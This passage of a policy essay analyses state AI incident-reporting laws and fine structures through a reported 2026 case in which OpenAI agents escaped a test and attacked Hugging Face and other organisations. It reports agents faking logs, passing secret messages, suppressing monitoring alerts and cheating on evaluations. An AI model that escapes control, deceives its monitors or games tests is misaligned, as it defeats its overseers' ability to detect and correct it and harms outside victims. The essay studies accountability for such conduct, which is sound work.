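The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control among the ways a catastrophic risk can arise. The agents' actions therefore fit the definition, except that they caused less harm than the threshold requires.

Under the loss-of-control rule, OpenAI could lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report any of these events, as long as nobody was hurt. But an injury doesn't have to be serious to require a report. If an escaped agent had cut the power to a building and one person had broken a wrist in the dark, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident.

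#### Deception without an injury

Under the deception clause, a developer has to report an event only if a model used "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena weren't sure that the agents had deceived anyone. The agents might have just used every available means to solve the task, and the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they did. METR's findings about secret messages and faked logs, published in late August, make deception much easier to argue. OpenAI could reply that the agents faked the logs to get a better score and weren't trying to subvert its monitoring. A court might not accept that distinction, because false logs also mislead whoever is monitoring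 the agents.

The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI. It covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which overstates the exception.

The condition about risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities could make it more dangerous, and they thought the attack was far from causing mass injury or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't specify what to compare the risk with. If the risk is compared with what people knew before the attack, hundreds of agents coordinating against an outside company was alarming news. But if the event itself has to increase the risk, OpenAI could argue that its models had been just as dangerous the day before. The word "demonstrates" seems to favor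 the first reading, because an event can demonstrate a risk that already existed.

The state would therefore have a respectable argument that OpenAI had to report the attack, though it could easily lose.

A later discovery might fit the clause better. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general noted that OpenAI had reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to prove that the agents used deception and that this showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

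The clause requires the model to deceive its own developer, so breaking into another organization's computers isn't enough by itself. The clause wouldn't cover the Anthropic, Meta or Australian incidents without evidence of such deception.

#### The same doubt in New York and Illinois

The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they would have left the same doubt if they had been in force. But a developer would have had less time to resolve it. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

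California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company still debating whether its model's behavior was "deceptive" could argue that it hadn't yet discovered a critical safety incident, though that argument would be harder to make under New York's wording.

### What the companies told California

OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the attack on July 21. If the attack was reportable and OpenAI knew enough by then to recognize this, it had to notify the Office of Emergency Services by August 5.

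On August 10, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of that office's homeland security division, told an Assembly hearing that the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke before METR published its findings, and a court could disagree with him.

According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack. That doesn't establish whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, and the public can't easily check because these reports are confidential. Whether Anthropic or Meta notified the state is also unconfirmed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that none of the three companies' incidents triggered the law.

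Hugging Face could have tried to report the attack itself, since SB 53 lets members of the public file reports. However, the office only has to review reports from developers.

The office might also have learned about the escapes from developers' regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But a developer has to summarize only the assessments it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum standard, a company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it less carefully.

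Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

#### A lawsuit based on older laws

California learned more through a formal investigation, which Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in September. He served OpenAI with a further subpoena around the start of October and sued the company on November 16. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

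The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws. One prohibits unfair competition, which includes misleading the public, and the other allows lawsuits over public nuisances. Neither law requires the state to prove 50 casualties.

The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer separately. The state also wants a judge to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more than the penalties.

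It's unconfirmed whether the state also relies on SB 53 in this lawsuit, and there is no public sign of a separate case under that law. But the state accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies, and these allegations resemble SB 53 violations that don't require a reportable incident. If the statements were about catastrophic risk, or if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation under SB 53.

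OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and was working constructively with the attorney general. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has ruled on these claims.

### Counting casualties and damage

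The Hugging Face attack was so far below the thresholds that nobody needed to count precisely. A worse incident could raise harder questions.

#### 49 casualties and 51

In the first of these invented cases, agents escape a test and disrupt a hospital's equipment. In the second, a user gets expert-level help from a model and makes a toxin. The model does what the user asks and doesn't deceive its developer.

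| Event | 49 people killed or seriously injured | 51 people killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped agents disrupt a hospital | Reportable as a loss of control that caused death or injury | Reportable |
| A user makes a toxin with the model's help | Probably not reportable | Reportable, if the risk was foreseeable |

The threshold determines the outcome only in the toxin case. SB 53 requires more than 50 casualties, so with 49, the developer could learn that its model had helped a mass murderer and have no duty under the law to tell the state.

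The total of deaths and serious injuries can also change after the event. Suppose 10 people die, 39 are in intensive care, and two go home with a cough. A month later, doctors find that those two have permanent lung damage. The total has arguably risen from 49 to 51, and the developer may now have to report an attack that it didn't have to report before. The developer and the state could also disagree about which patients are seriously injured.

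Counting serious injuries together with deaths makes sense for most disasters. A nerve agent that killed five people and left 200 paralyzed would be catastrophic by any ordinary standard, but a threshold based only on deaths would miss it.

The lower right cell has a condition because a catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable. If a model helped someone kill 200 people in a way that no competent tester could have foreseen, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had come to pass. The wording leaves room for this reading, but a court would probably resist it, because lawmakers presumably want most of all to hear about harms that nobody foresaw.

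#### One loss of $1.2 billion and 1,200 smaller ones

If an unsupervised model destroyed $1.2 billion worth of a bank's records in one attack, the loss would exceed the threshold. If 1,200 businesses lost $1 million each, whether their combined losses exceeded it would depend on what "a single incident" means. Agents that escaped from one test and attacked all the businesses over a weekend would probably have caused a single incident. If the losses came from unrelated escapes over a year, the state would have trouble combining them to reach the threshold.

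The hardest cases would be in between. For example, the same sandbox flaw might let agents out five times in two months, with different tests, agents and victims each time. Insurers have fought over similar questions for decades. After the September 11 attacks, juries disagreed on whether the destruction of the World Trade Center was one event or two, depending on the wording of the insurance policies.

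The single-incident rule protects a developer from having thousands of minor, largely unrelated frauds counted together as a catastrophe. But thousands of copies of an AI agent can run at once, so the harm they cause may well be spread across many victims. OpenAI's 80 losses of control and more than 100 notified organizations suggest that a series of small events is at least as realistic as one enormous attack.

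#### What counts as damage

Suppose hackers using a model cause $40 million in damage to a listed company, and its shares lose $3 billion in value. Only the $40 million counts, because all three states exclude losses in share value. This exclusion is sensible because share prices can fall on rumors, and a fall often reflects damage the law already counts. Without it, a modest attack on a very large company could pass the $1 billion threshold if the stock market fell that day.

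Stolen data is harder to value. When an agent copies a database, the owner still has the original, so it's unclear whether the owner has suffered a "loss of" property. SB 53 covers intangible property, and a court could find that a trade secret lost value because it was no longer secret. But medical records have no obvious market price, and their exposure could harm millions of patients without causing anywhere near $1 billion in property damage. This could be true of the alleged access to health databases, depending on what the agents saw.

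#### What "materially contribute" demands

In the Hugging Face attack, a material contribution would have been easy to prove, because OpenAI ran the test and its agents carried out the attack.

Whether a model materially contributed would be much harder to judge if a person committed the crime with some help from it. Suppose a chemist has made most of a nerve agent alone but can't get the last step to work, and a model solves in an hour what would have taken the chemist another month. The model's help was important, but the attack would probably have happened anyway. "Materially" suggests that the help must make a real difference, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether speeding up an attack by a month is enough.

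The chemist might also use models from three developers, each for a different part of the work. More than one contribution can be material, so all three might have to report the attack. A developer that saw only harmless-looking questions might not know that its model had contributed.

### Are high thresholds worth what they miss?

The best argument for a high threshold is that it filters out events the state doesn't need to know about. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every attempt, officials might receive thousands of reports about behavior that affected no one outside a laboratory, and could overlook the few that mattered.

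A casualty figure is also fairly clear. Borderline injuries are a problem, but counting victims is still easier than deciding whether a model was deceptive or whether catastrophic risk had materially increased. A company that could owe $1 million for failing to report an incident can reasonably want to know what counts as one.

The criticism is that the state learns least about near misses, where a report would be most useful. Only the developer may know about a near miss, whereas the police and the press will already know about an attack that kills 60 people. Both the lawmakers behind the state laws and OpenAI called the 2026 incidents a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A warning system that may not require reports of such events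 is hard to justify.

The burden of reporting is a weak reason to set the threshold so high, because an initial report under SB 53 needs only a few basic facts. If OpenAI had reported each of its 80 losses of control, the state would have received 80 short reports. An agency could probably process that many, although investigating them all would be harder.

Lawmakers could also drop the mass-casualty requirement and still have a clear threshold. They could, for example, require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to a computer outside its developer's control. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches, but not a model that cheats within its own test. Arnold and Llerena propose broader criteria, including unexpected behavior, signs of advanced biological or cyber abilities, and security failures. Their criteria would catch more incidents, but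 developers would have to make harder judgments. Arnold and Llerena would also give companies more time to report less urgent events and keep the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The definition did not require an injury, but the state would have faced the same argument about whether the risk had increased.

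OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. On September 16 it published its own framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. That is a lower threshold for disclosure than the state's, but it is voluntary. In New York, RAISE Act 2.0 would require developers to report a significant increase in a model's risk even if nobody had been hurt.

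### Where 50, 100 and $1 billion came from

The public documents behind SB 53 don't explain how its numbers were chosen. The legislature's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, describe the danger of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not why a catastrophe should require more than 50 casualties. The California State Assembly analysis repeats the figures without justifying them, and committee staff gave no reason when the casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50. An explanation may exist elsewhere, but none of these documents cites one.

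New York and Illinois then adopted California's figures, and Anthropic used them in its draft federal bill. This shows that lawmakers and companies found the figures acceptable, but it isn't independent evidence that the figures are right.

The figures are roughly consistent with each other. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million in cost-benefit analyses of safety rules. At that value, 50 deaths are equivalent to about $650 million and 100 deaths to about $1.3 billion, so $1 billion lies between them. There is no sign that the drafters did this calculation. The comparison does not hold for injuries, because SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, while the department assigns most injuries a much lower value.

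To decide when a developer should have to report an incident, lawmakers would have to weigh the burden of unnecessary reports against the value of an early warning. The resulting threshold could be far below 50 casualties, and this arithmetic can't determine it.

Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The thresholds are in the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which this duty doesn't cover. In New York, the AI office's annual reports, which start in 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the RAISE Act as a whole.

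## What the size and escalation of fines do to a developer's incentives

For the same late document, a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue could owe at most $1 million in California and almost $2 billion in the European Union. The table below applies the main laws and bills to that developer and to a much smaller one. Both developers are imaginary, and the comparison rests on these assumptions:

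- The smaller developer has just over $500 million in revenue, because a company with exactly $500 million would escape the main fines in the enacted state laws. It spent $200 million on computing to train its model, and less than $1 billion on frontier models over three years.
- The larger developer spent $2 billion on computing to train its model.
- Each developer publishes a required safety document 30 days late. The delay is one violation, except where a bill counts by the day.
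- One euro is worth $1.15.

| Law or bill | Smaller developer, first violation | Larger developer, first violation | Smaller developer, later violation | Larger developer, later violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| RAISE bill as passed in June 2025 | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million | $30 million |
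| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed) | Not covered | $30 million | Not covered | $90 million |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $20 million | $200 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| EU AI Act | $17 million | $1.95 billion | $17 million | $1.95 billion |

The SB 1047 amounts would have applied only if the missing document led to harm or an imminent threat. The EU amounts apply only if the violation was intentional or negligent. Anthropic's AEGIS draft isn't in the table because the size of its fines is unconfirmed.

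The larger developer has 130 times the revenue of the smaller one, but most of the American caps are the same for both. One million dollars is about 17 hours of revenue for the smaller company and 8 minutes for the larger one. Real companies such as Meta can be larger. With more than $200 billion in revenue in 2025, Meta takes in $1 million in less than three minutes.

Daily fines don't fix this mismatch. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 30-day delay could cost the smaller developer 6 percent of its annual revenue, which is more than the EU could fine it. The same delay could cost the larger developer less than 0.05 percent.

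### When a fine is large enough to change a decision

Economists usually analyze fines with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people compare what they gain from an offense with the punishment they risk. If Y is the gain, f is the fine and p is the probability of paying it, the offender's expected utility is:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

U stands for how much the offender values each outcome. For a company that cares only about money, U is the amount of money, so the formula simplifies to Y − pf. Such a company breaks the law whenever Y is greater than pf.

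A developer that breaks a safety rule gains whatever it would have cost to comply. If that cost is C, the developer complies when:

C < p × f

The right side is the expected penalty. The table shows the most a developer would spend on compliance to avoid a fine at the cap.

| Chance of paying | Cap of $1 million | Cap of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 percent | $100,000 | $1 million |
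| 25 percent | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| 50 percent | $500,000 | $5 million |
| 100 percent | $1 million | $10 million |

Suppose a developer has promised to have outsiders test each model, and the next test would cost $400,000. If fines were capped at $1 million, it would run the test only if it thought the chance of paying the full fine for skipping it was above 40 percent. Raising the cap to $10 million would lower that figure to 4 percent.

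The test might also delay the release. If the delay cost the developer $5 million in profit, compliance would cost $5.4 million in total. A $1 million fine couldn't outweigh that even if the developer was certain to pay it, and a $10 million fine would outweigh it only if the chance of paying was above 54 percent.

The chance that a violation leads to a fine is probably well below 100 percent. If there is a 50 percent chance that the attorney general learns of a violation, a 50 percent chance that the office then sues, and an 80 percent chance that it wins, the developer has a 20 percent chance of paying. The fine may also be smaller than the cap. If a judge imposed half of a $1 million cap, the expected penalty would be 20 percent of $500,000, or $100,000.

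The developer's calculation also leaves out most of the harm to other people. If the $5.4 million test reduced the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000, it would save society $10 million on average, which is more than the test costs. But a developer that considered only the fine would skip the test under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who developed Becker's approach, propose closing this gap by setting the fine equal to the harm divided by the probability that the violator pays. If a violation causes $2 million in expected harm and violators pay a quarter of the time, the fine should be $8 million. None of the state laws calculates fines this way.

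Under Becker's model, the state should set large fines and impose them rarely, because raising the cap on fines costs it almost nothing, while catching more violations takes investigators and lawyers. However, a company that could owe $10 million will spend more on its defense than one that could owe $1 million, which may lower the state's chance of winning. Annual audits raise the chance of catching a violation without the state hiring many more investigators.

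A fine can also depend on what the violator gained. New York raised its maximum criminal fines for corporations in 2025, and the New York State Senate's *Myrie Bill Increasing Corporate Penalties Signed Into Law* (2025) lists a cap of $80,000 for a felony or up to three times the financial gain from an offense. With a fine of three times the gain, a company of any size loses money on average by breaking the law if the chance of paying is above one in three.

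The 2025 law applies only to criminal convictions, so it doesn't cover ordinary violations of the RAISE Act. The same formula would cap the fine for the skipped test at $16.2 million. A court would have to estimate how much the developer saved, which would be harder than looking up its revenue.

### Costs that can be larger than the fine

A lawsuit by the attorney general can cost a developer much more than the penalty. If X is the total of the other losses that follow a proven violation, the developer complies when C < p × (f + X). For the larger developer, a loss of 0.1 percent of annual sales would be $65 million, or 65 times the state cap for a first violation.

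Court orders can be especially expensive. If one model brings in a tenth of the larger developer's revenue, an order halting it for a week would cost the company about $125 million in sales. The original text of the RAISE Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026), allowed such orders, but the amended penalty clause doesn't.

*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary by a supporter of AI regulation, described the original version of the bill as already "bending over backwards to avoid imposing substantial costs" on developers, even if the state tried to enforce it.

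Losing customers' trust may matter more than a fine, but that probably depends on who was harmed. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that US regulators had pursued over misleading financial statements. They estimated that lost reputation cost these companies more than seven times as much as all their legal penalties. For environmental violations, however, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that companies' market value fell by about the amount of the legal penalties, with little sign of a separate loss of reputation.

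This is probably because false financial accounts hurt investors and business partners, who can take their money elsewhere, while pollution mostly hurts strangers. If the same is true of AI, concern for reputation would discourage developers from lying to customers about a model's safety more than from skipping a test for biological-weapons risk, since the victims of an attack may never have been customers.

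When a violation leads to an injury, the developer risks private lawsuits as well as fines. Victims could use the promise it broke in its framework to help argue that it was negligent. A state can also sue under older laws, as California did against OpenAI.

Investors may also react to a fine. US securities rules require public companies to disclose material lawsuits, but companies can usually leave out a damages claim worth less than 10 percent of their current assets. A $1 million fine would rarely reach that level at a company with over $500 million in revenue. The facts behind the fine might still be important enough to disclose, for example if a flagship model had failed its safety tests. Investors who bought shares based on false safety claims could sue for fraud, even if the company was private.

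These consequences make a $1 million cap a stronger deterrent than it looks, but almost all of them occur only if the violation becomes public. Because the states keep incident reports confidential, a developer could report a serious incident late and suffer no loss of reputation unless the state sued. Customers may also have few alternatives if every leading developer has had similar incidents.

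### When a disaster costs more than the company has

A company also can't pay more than it owns, so raising the fine for a catastrophe above that amount doesn't deter it further. Economists call a company that can't pay in full judgment-proof, after Steven Shavell's paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and the developer could pay at most $20 billion. A precaution costing $50 million would reduce the chance of the disaster from 0.4 percent to 0.3 percent. That would save society $100 million on average, so the developer should take the precaution.

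If the developer had to pay for any harm its model caused, however careful it had been, the precaution would reduce its expected payments by only $20 million, or 0.1 percent of the $20 billion it can pay. The developer would save money by skipping the precaution.

If the developer pays only when it was negligent, it gains by taking the precaution, which costs $50 million but removes its whole expected payment of $80 million (0.4 percent of $20 billion). Shavell found that a negligence rule works better than strict liability for this reason, though it also fails when the company's assets are low enough, which in this example means below $12.5 billion. A negligence rule also requires a court to recognize, after the disaster, which precaution the developer should have taken.

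Adding a fine wouldn't help if a company already owes more than it has. Even raising the fine from $1 million to $1 billion wouldn't make it take more care. A fine also wouldn't help if a disaster was bad enough to stop the courts from working, because nobody would collect anything.

The problem is a good reason to fine developers before a disaster, when they can still pay. The state laws do this by fining developers for skipping a test even if nobody was hurt. But the problem doesn't justify capping fines at $1 million, since both imaginary developers could pay more.

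Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose, for example by putting a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets. SB 1047's rule on affiliated companies would have made this harder, though it couldn't have helped if the disaster cost more than the whole group owned. The enacted state laws have no similar rule.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When someone sues over a smaller harm that could have been much worse, the court would award the victim ordinary damages, then add punitive damages for the risk of a disaster too large for the developer to pay for.

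Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and causes $2 million in damage to a hospital supplier. Experts persuade the court that the developer's conduct had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss from that disaster is $100 million, so the developer would pay the supplier up to $102 million. If several victims sued over the same danger, the courts would have to divide the $100 million among the cases.

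This would give developers a reason to prevent catastrophes even if they couldn't pay for the damage afterward. It would also reward whoever brought the case, so enforcement wouldn't depend on an attorney general's budget.

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the probability. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would be $1 million instead of $100 million, and qualified experts could disagree by a factor of 100. Supporters can reply that ignoring the risk is the same as assuming it is zero, which is probably a worse estimate than either.

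American law on punitive damages is another obstacle, because courts usually require malice or recklessness. Weil wants to drop that requirement, but SB 1047 would have allowed punitive damages only under an existing section of California's Civil Code, which requires clear and convincing proof of oppression, fraud or malice.

The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The award in the example is 50 times the ordinary damages. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the court accepted a very high ratio partly because the defendant's plan could have caused much more harm than it did. That helps Weil's argument, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the court ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would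 include nearly all the victims of a possible catastrophe.

The proposal also depends on there being a victim who can sue. If a developer skips its tests and no one is harmed, there may be no lawsuit. A state fine can cover that case, but its current size doesn't reflect the risk. And a developer facing $100 million in punitive damages would be eager to settle early and keep the details secret.

### Reasons for a lower first fine

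New York and Illinois allow three times as much for a later violation as for the first. This is fairly ordinary. The US Justice Department's maximums in eCFR's *Adjustments to penalties for violations occurring after November 2, 2015*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, include several similar scales:

| Federal law | First violation | Later violation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | $131,308 | $262,614 | 2 |
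| Americans with Disabilities Act, public accommodations | $118,225 | $236,451 | 2 |
| Law on access to clinics, nonviolent obstruction | $21,049 | $31,670 | 1.5 |
| Immigration law, per unauthorized worker | $5,724 (first order) | $28,619 (third and later orders) | 5 |

One reason for a lower first fine is that careful companies make mistakes. A developer might misread a deadline or leave a required summary out of a long report. A large fine wouldn't prevent many of these errors, and it would cost a careful company as much as a careless one.

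New laws are also unclear, because no court has decided what makes a framework "compliant" or when deception by a model shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The first developer to lose a case on one of these points would be fined over a requirement that had been unclear to every developer. After that ruling, a second violation would be harder to excuse.

A repeat violation is also evidence that a developer is careless. Suppose 90 percent of developers are careful and have a 10 percent chance of violating the law in a given year, while the other 10 percent are careless and have an 80 percent chance. If the state knows only that a developer violated the law this year, the chance that the developer is careless is 47 percent. If the developer violates it again next year, the chance rises to 88 percent. A larger fine for the second violation would therefore fall mostly on careless developers.

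In *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (1991), Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld examined whether a second offense should carry a higher fine than the first. In their model, people can commit up to two offenses, and a record of one offense helps the state judge how inclined a person is to offend. They found that the best fine for the second offense can be higher than the first, the same, or lower, depending on what one assumes about offenders' gains. Their results therefore support rising fines as a reasonable option but not as a general rule.

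Escalation can also make the first fine a stronger deterrent. Once a developer has paid $1 million for a first violation, the cap for any later violation is $2 million higher. If the developer expects a 50 percent chance of paying the maximum for a second violation, the first effectively costs it $2 million, which is the $1 million fine plus half of the $2 million increase.

### Reasons for a high first fine

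The case for starting low assumes that there will be a second violation to punish, which may not be true of catastrophic risk. If a developer skips its first promised test for biological weapons and then releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, a $3 million cap on the fine for its next violation would come too late to prevent the harm.

Rising fines also work much less well when the state misses most violations, because a developer may never reach the higher cap. Suppose the higher cap applies only after the state has proved an earlier violation, and each violation has a 10 percent chance of leading to a fine. A developer that commits five violations then has about an 8 percent chance of being fined at least twice. If each violation had a 50 percent chance of leading to a fine, that figure would be 81 percent.

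The reasons for leniency also don't seem to justify a low cap. A judge can fine a company $10,000 for an honest mistake whether the cap is $1 million or $10 million, because all three state laws tie the amount to severity. The lower cap changes the result only when the judge thinks the violation deserves more than $1 million. Such violations are likely to be knowing and dangerous, so honest error and unclear duties would be poor excuses for them.

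A developer could answer that judges make mistakes too, and that most cases settle before a judge rules. With a $10 million cap, the attorney general could press a company to pay $2 million over a minor lapse. This concern is fair, but lawmakers could address it with a low cap for minor or unintentional violations and a high cap for dangerous ones, including first violations. California briefly considered a scale of fines based on knowledge and danger in 2025, although its highest tier required a repeat violation.

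Lawmakers could also let the cap keep rising with repeat violations. Federal drug law caps the penalty for a business that recklessly distributes certain laboratory supplies at $250,000 for a first violation. For a later one, the cap is $250,000 or double the previous penalty, whichever is greater, according to the eCFR. The Justice Department has since raised the $250,000 figure to $498,517 for inflation. A company that kept breaking that law could eventually face a penalty large enough to matter to it, whereas a New York developer's tenth violation has the same $3 million cap as its second.

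#### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can make a violation more common. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed this in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Some parents picked up their children after the 4 p.m. deadline, so a teacher had to wait with them.

The researchers counted late parents for 20 weeks. For the first four weeks, no center charged a fine. In the fifth week, six centers began fining parents 10 shekels per child for being more than ten minutes late. The fine was small next to the monthly fee of about 1,400 shekels. The other four made no change and served as a comparison group.

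Late arrivals rose at the six centers with the fine and settled at about twice their earlier level, while they stayed about the same at the comparison centers. The six centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents kept coming late at the higher rate until the study ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini's title, "A Fine Is a Price," gives one explanation. Before the fine, late parents were imposing on a teacher, and many felt bad about it. Afterward, they could think of the extra time as a service they had paid for. Another possibility is that parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them.

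Something similar could happen at an AI developer. The legislative findings in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment behind the current RAISE Act, note that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before the law. A safety team that wanted to keep an expensive test could once argue that skipping it would break a public promise. Now a manager can reply that the fine would be $1 million at most. For the larger developer, that is a much smaller share of monthly revenue than 10 shekels was of the monthly day-care fee.

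The comparison has limits. The parents paid a routine charge on their bill, while a developer would have to fight a public lawsuit and might lose customers. Companies may also feel less guilt than parents, so a fine would have less guilt to replace. The study tested only one small fine, so it doesn't suggest that a large one would backfire. If anything, the study is a reason to avoid fines that are high enough to notice but too low to deter.

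### What counts as one violation

The state laws cap the fine for each violation, so how a court counts violations can matter more than the cap. Suppose a large developer releases four models in a year without the required transparency reports, fails to publish its framework, and misses all four quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Each of the nine documents is 30 days late when the attorney general sues.

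| How the court counts | Violations | California | New York, if all but one count as later violations | New York, if a later violation requires an earlier judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure to comply | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| By model | 4 | $4 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| By document | 9 | $9 million | $25 million | $9 million |
| By document and day | 270 | $270 million | $808 million | $270 million |

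In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer can owe a fine for failing to publish "a compliant document", making "a statement" that breaks the rules, or failing to report "an incident". The singular nouns suggest that each document, statement or incident is a separate violation. New York's wording is similar.

Violations of the framework are harder to count, because the law refers only to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a developer breaks six promises for each of three models, a court could find one violation, three, six or eighteen. The number might depend on how finely the developer divided its promises when it wrote the framework.

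Courts seem unlikely to count violations by the day under the main penalty clauses. New York legislators wrote daily fines into another part of the RAISE Act, for missing disclosure statements, and into a law on social media companies. Under New York State Senate's *Violations and remedies*, a social media company that fails to post its terms of service can owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. After 67 days, it could owe more for one violation than a frontier developer could owe for a first violation of any length. A court would probably infer from these examples that the legislature deliberately left daily counting out of the main RAISE Act fine.

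A developer can break several rules at once. If it skips a promised test and then claims in its transparency report that the test took place, it has broken its framework and made a false statement. The state might also argue that a report containing a false claim isn't compliant, which would be a third violation, though a court might object to punishing the same lie twice. For all three, California could seek up to $3 million, and New York up to $7 million if every violation after the first counted as a later one.

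Besides the question of whether the state must win an earlier case, New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the official text of the penalty clause, leaves several others open:

- **Different rules.** New York has one cap for "a first violation", and Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* has one for "the first violation". A developer in New York might argue that its first late document and its first false statement are each "a first violation", with a total cap of $2 million. The Illinois wording seems to allow only one first violation per developer, which would make the total $4 million.
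- **Old violations.** Neither law has a time limit, so a late report in 2028 could raise the cap for a skipped test in 2040.
- **Settlements.** A company often pays to end a case without admitting that it broke the law. It's unclear whether its next violation would then count as its first.
- **Mergers.** If a company with a previous violation buys another developer, the laws don't specify whether the developer inherits that history.

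Other laws avoid some of these problems. The immigration penalties in the Justice Department's list rise with each *order* against an employer, which leaves less room to dispute whether an unproven violation counts. The federal bank-fraud law allows penalties of about $2.5 million a day for a continuing violation but generally caps the total at about $12.6 million. A similar cap in RAISE Act 2.0 would prevent a forgotten web page from leading to a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would also remove the financial pressure on a company to comply after the first few days.

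Uncertainty about how violations are counted could strengthen or weaken deterrence. A cautious developer may plan for the highest possible fine, so the law could deter more than its $1 million cap suggests. But the attorney general may accept a small settlement rather than spend a year litigating the question.

### Whether high fines make developers less candid

Developers can be fined for breaking their frameworks, so they already have some reason to keep them vague, and a higher fine strengthens that reason.

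Suppose a framework contains 40 specific promises, and the developer has a 5 percent chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. If each broken promise has a 20 percent chance of leading to a $1 million fine, the developer would pay an average of $400,000 a year. Rewriting the framework with 10 specific promises would reduce that to $100,000. With a $10 million fine, the same rewrite would save $3 million a year instead of $300,000.

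High fines may encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because the state laws set weak standards for how specific a framework must be. But low fines don't guarantee candor. According to the findings behind New York's amended act, "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient", even though most of this disclosure was voluntary at the time. A developer that wanted to avoid embarrassment already had a reason to be vague.

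The better remedy is probably to penalize vague frameworks. If a framework has to be specific enough for an auditor to check, a developer can't avoid the risk of a fine by writing less. Lawmakers could also set small fines for accidental breaches and large ones for knowing breaches. The good-faith exception in the state laws doesn't cover a developer that accidentally breaks a promise in its framework.

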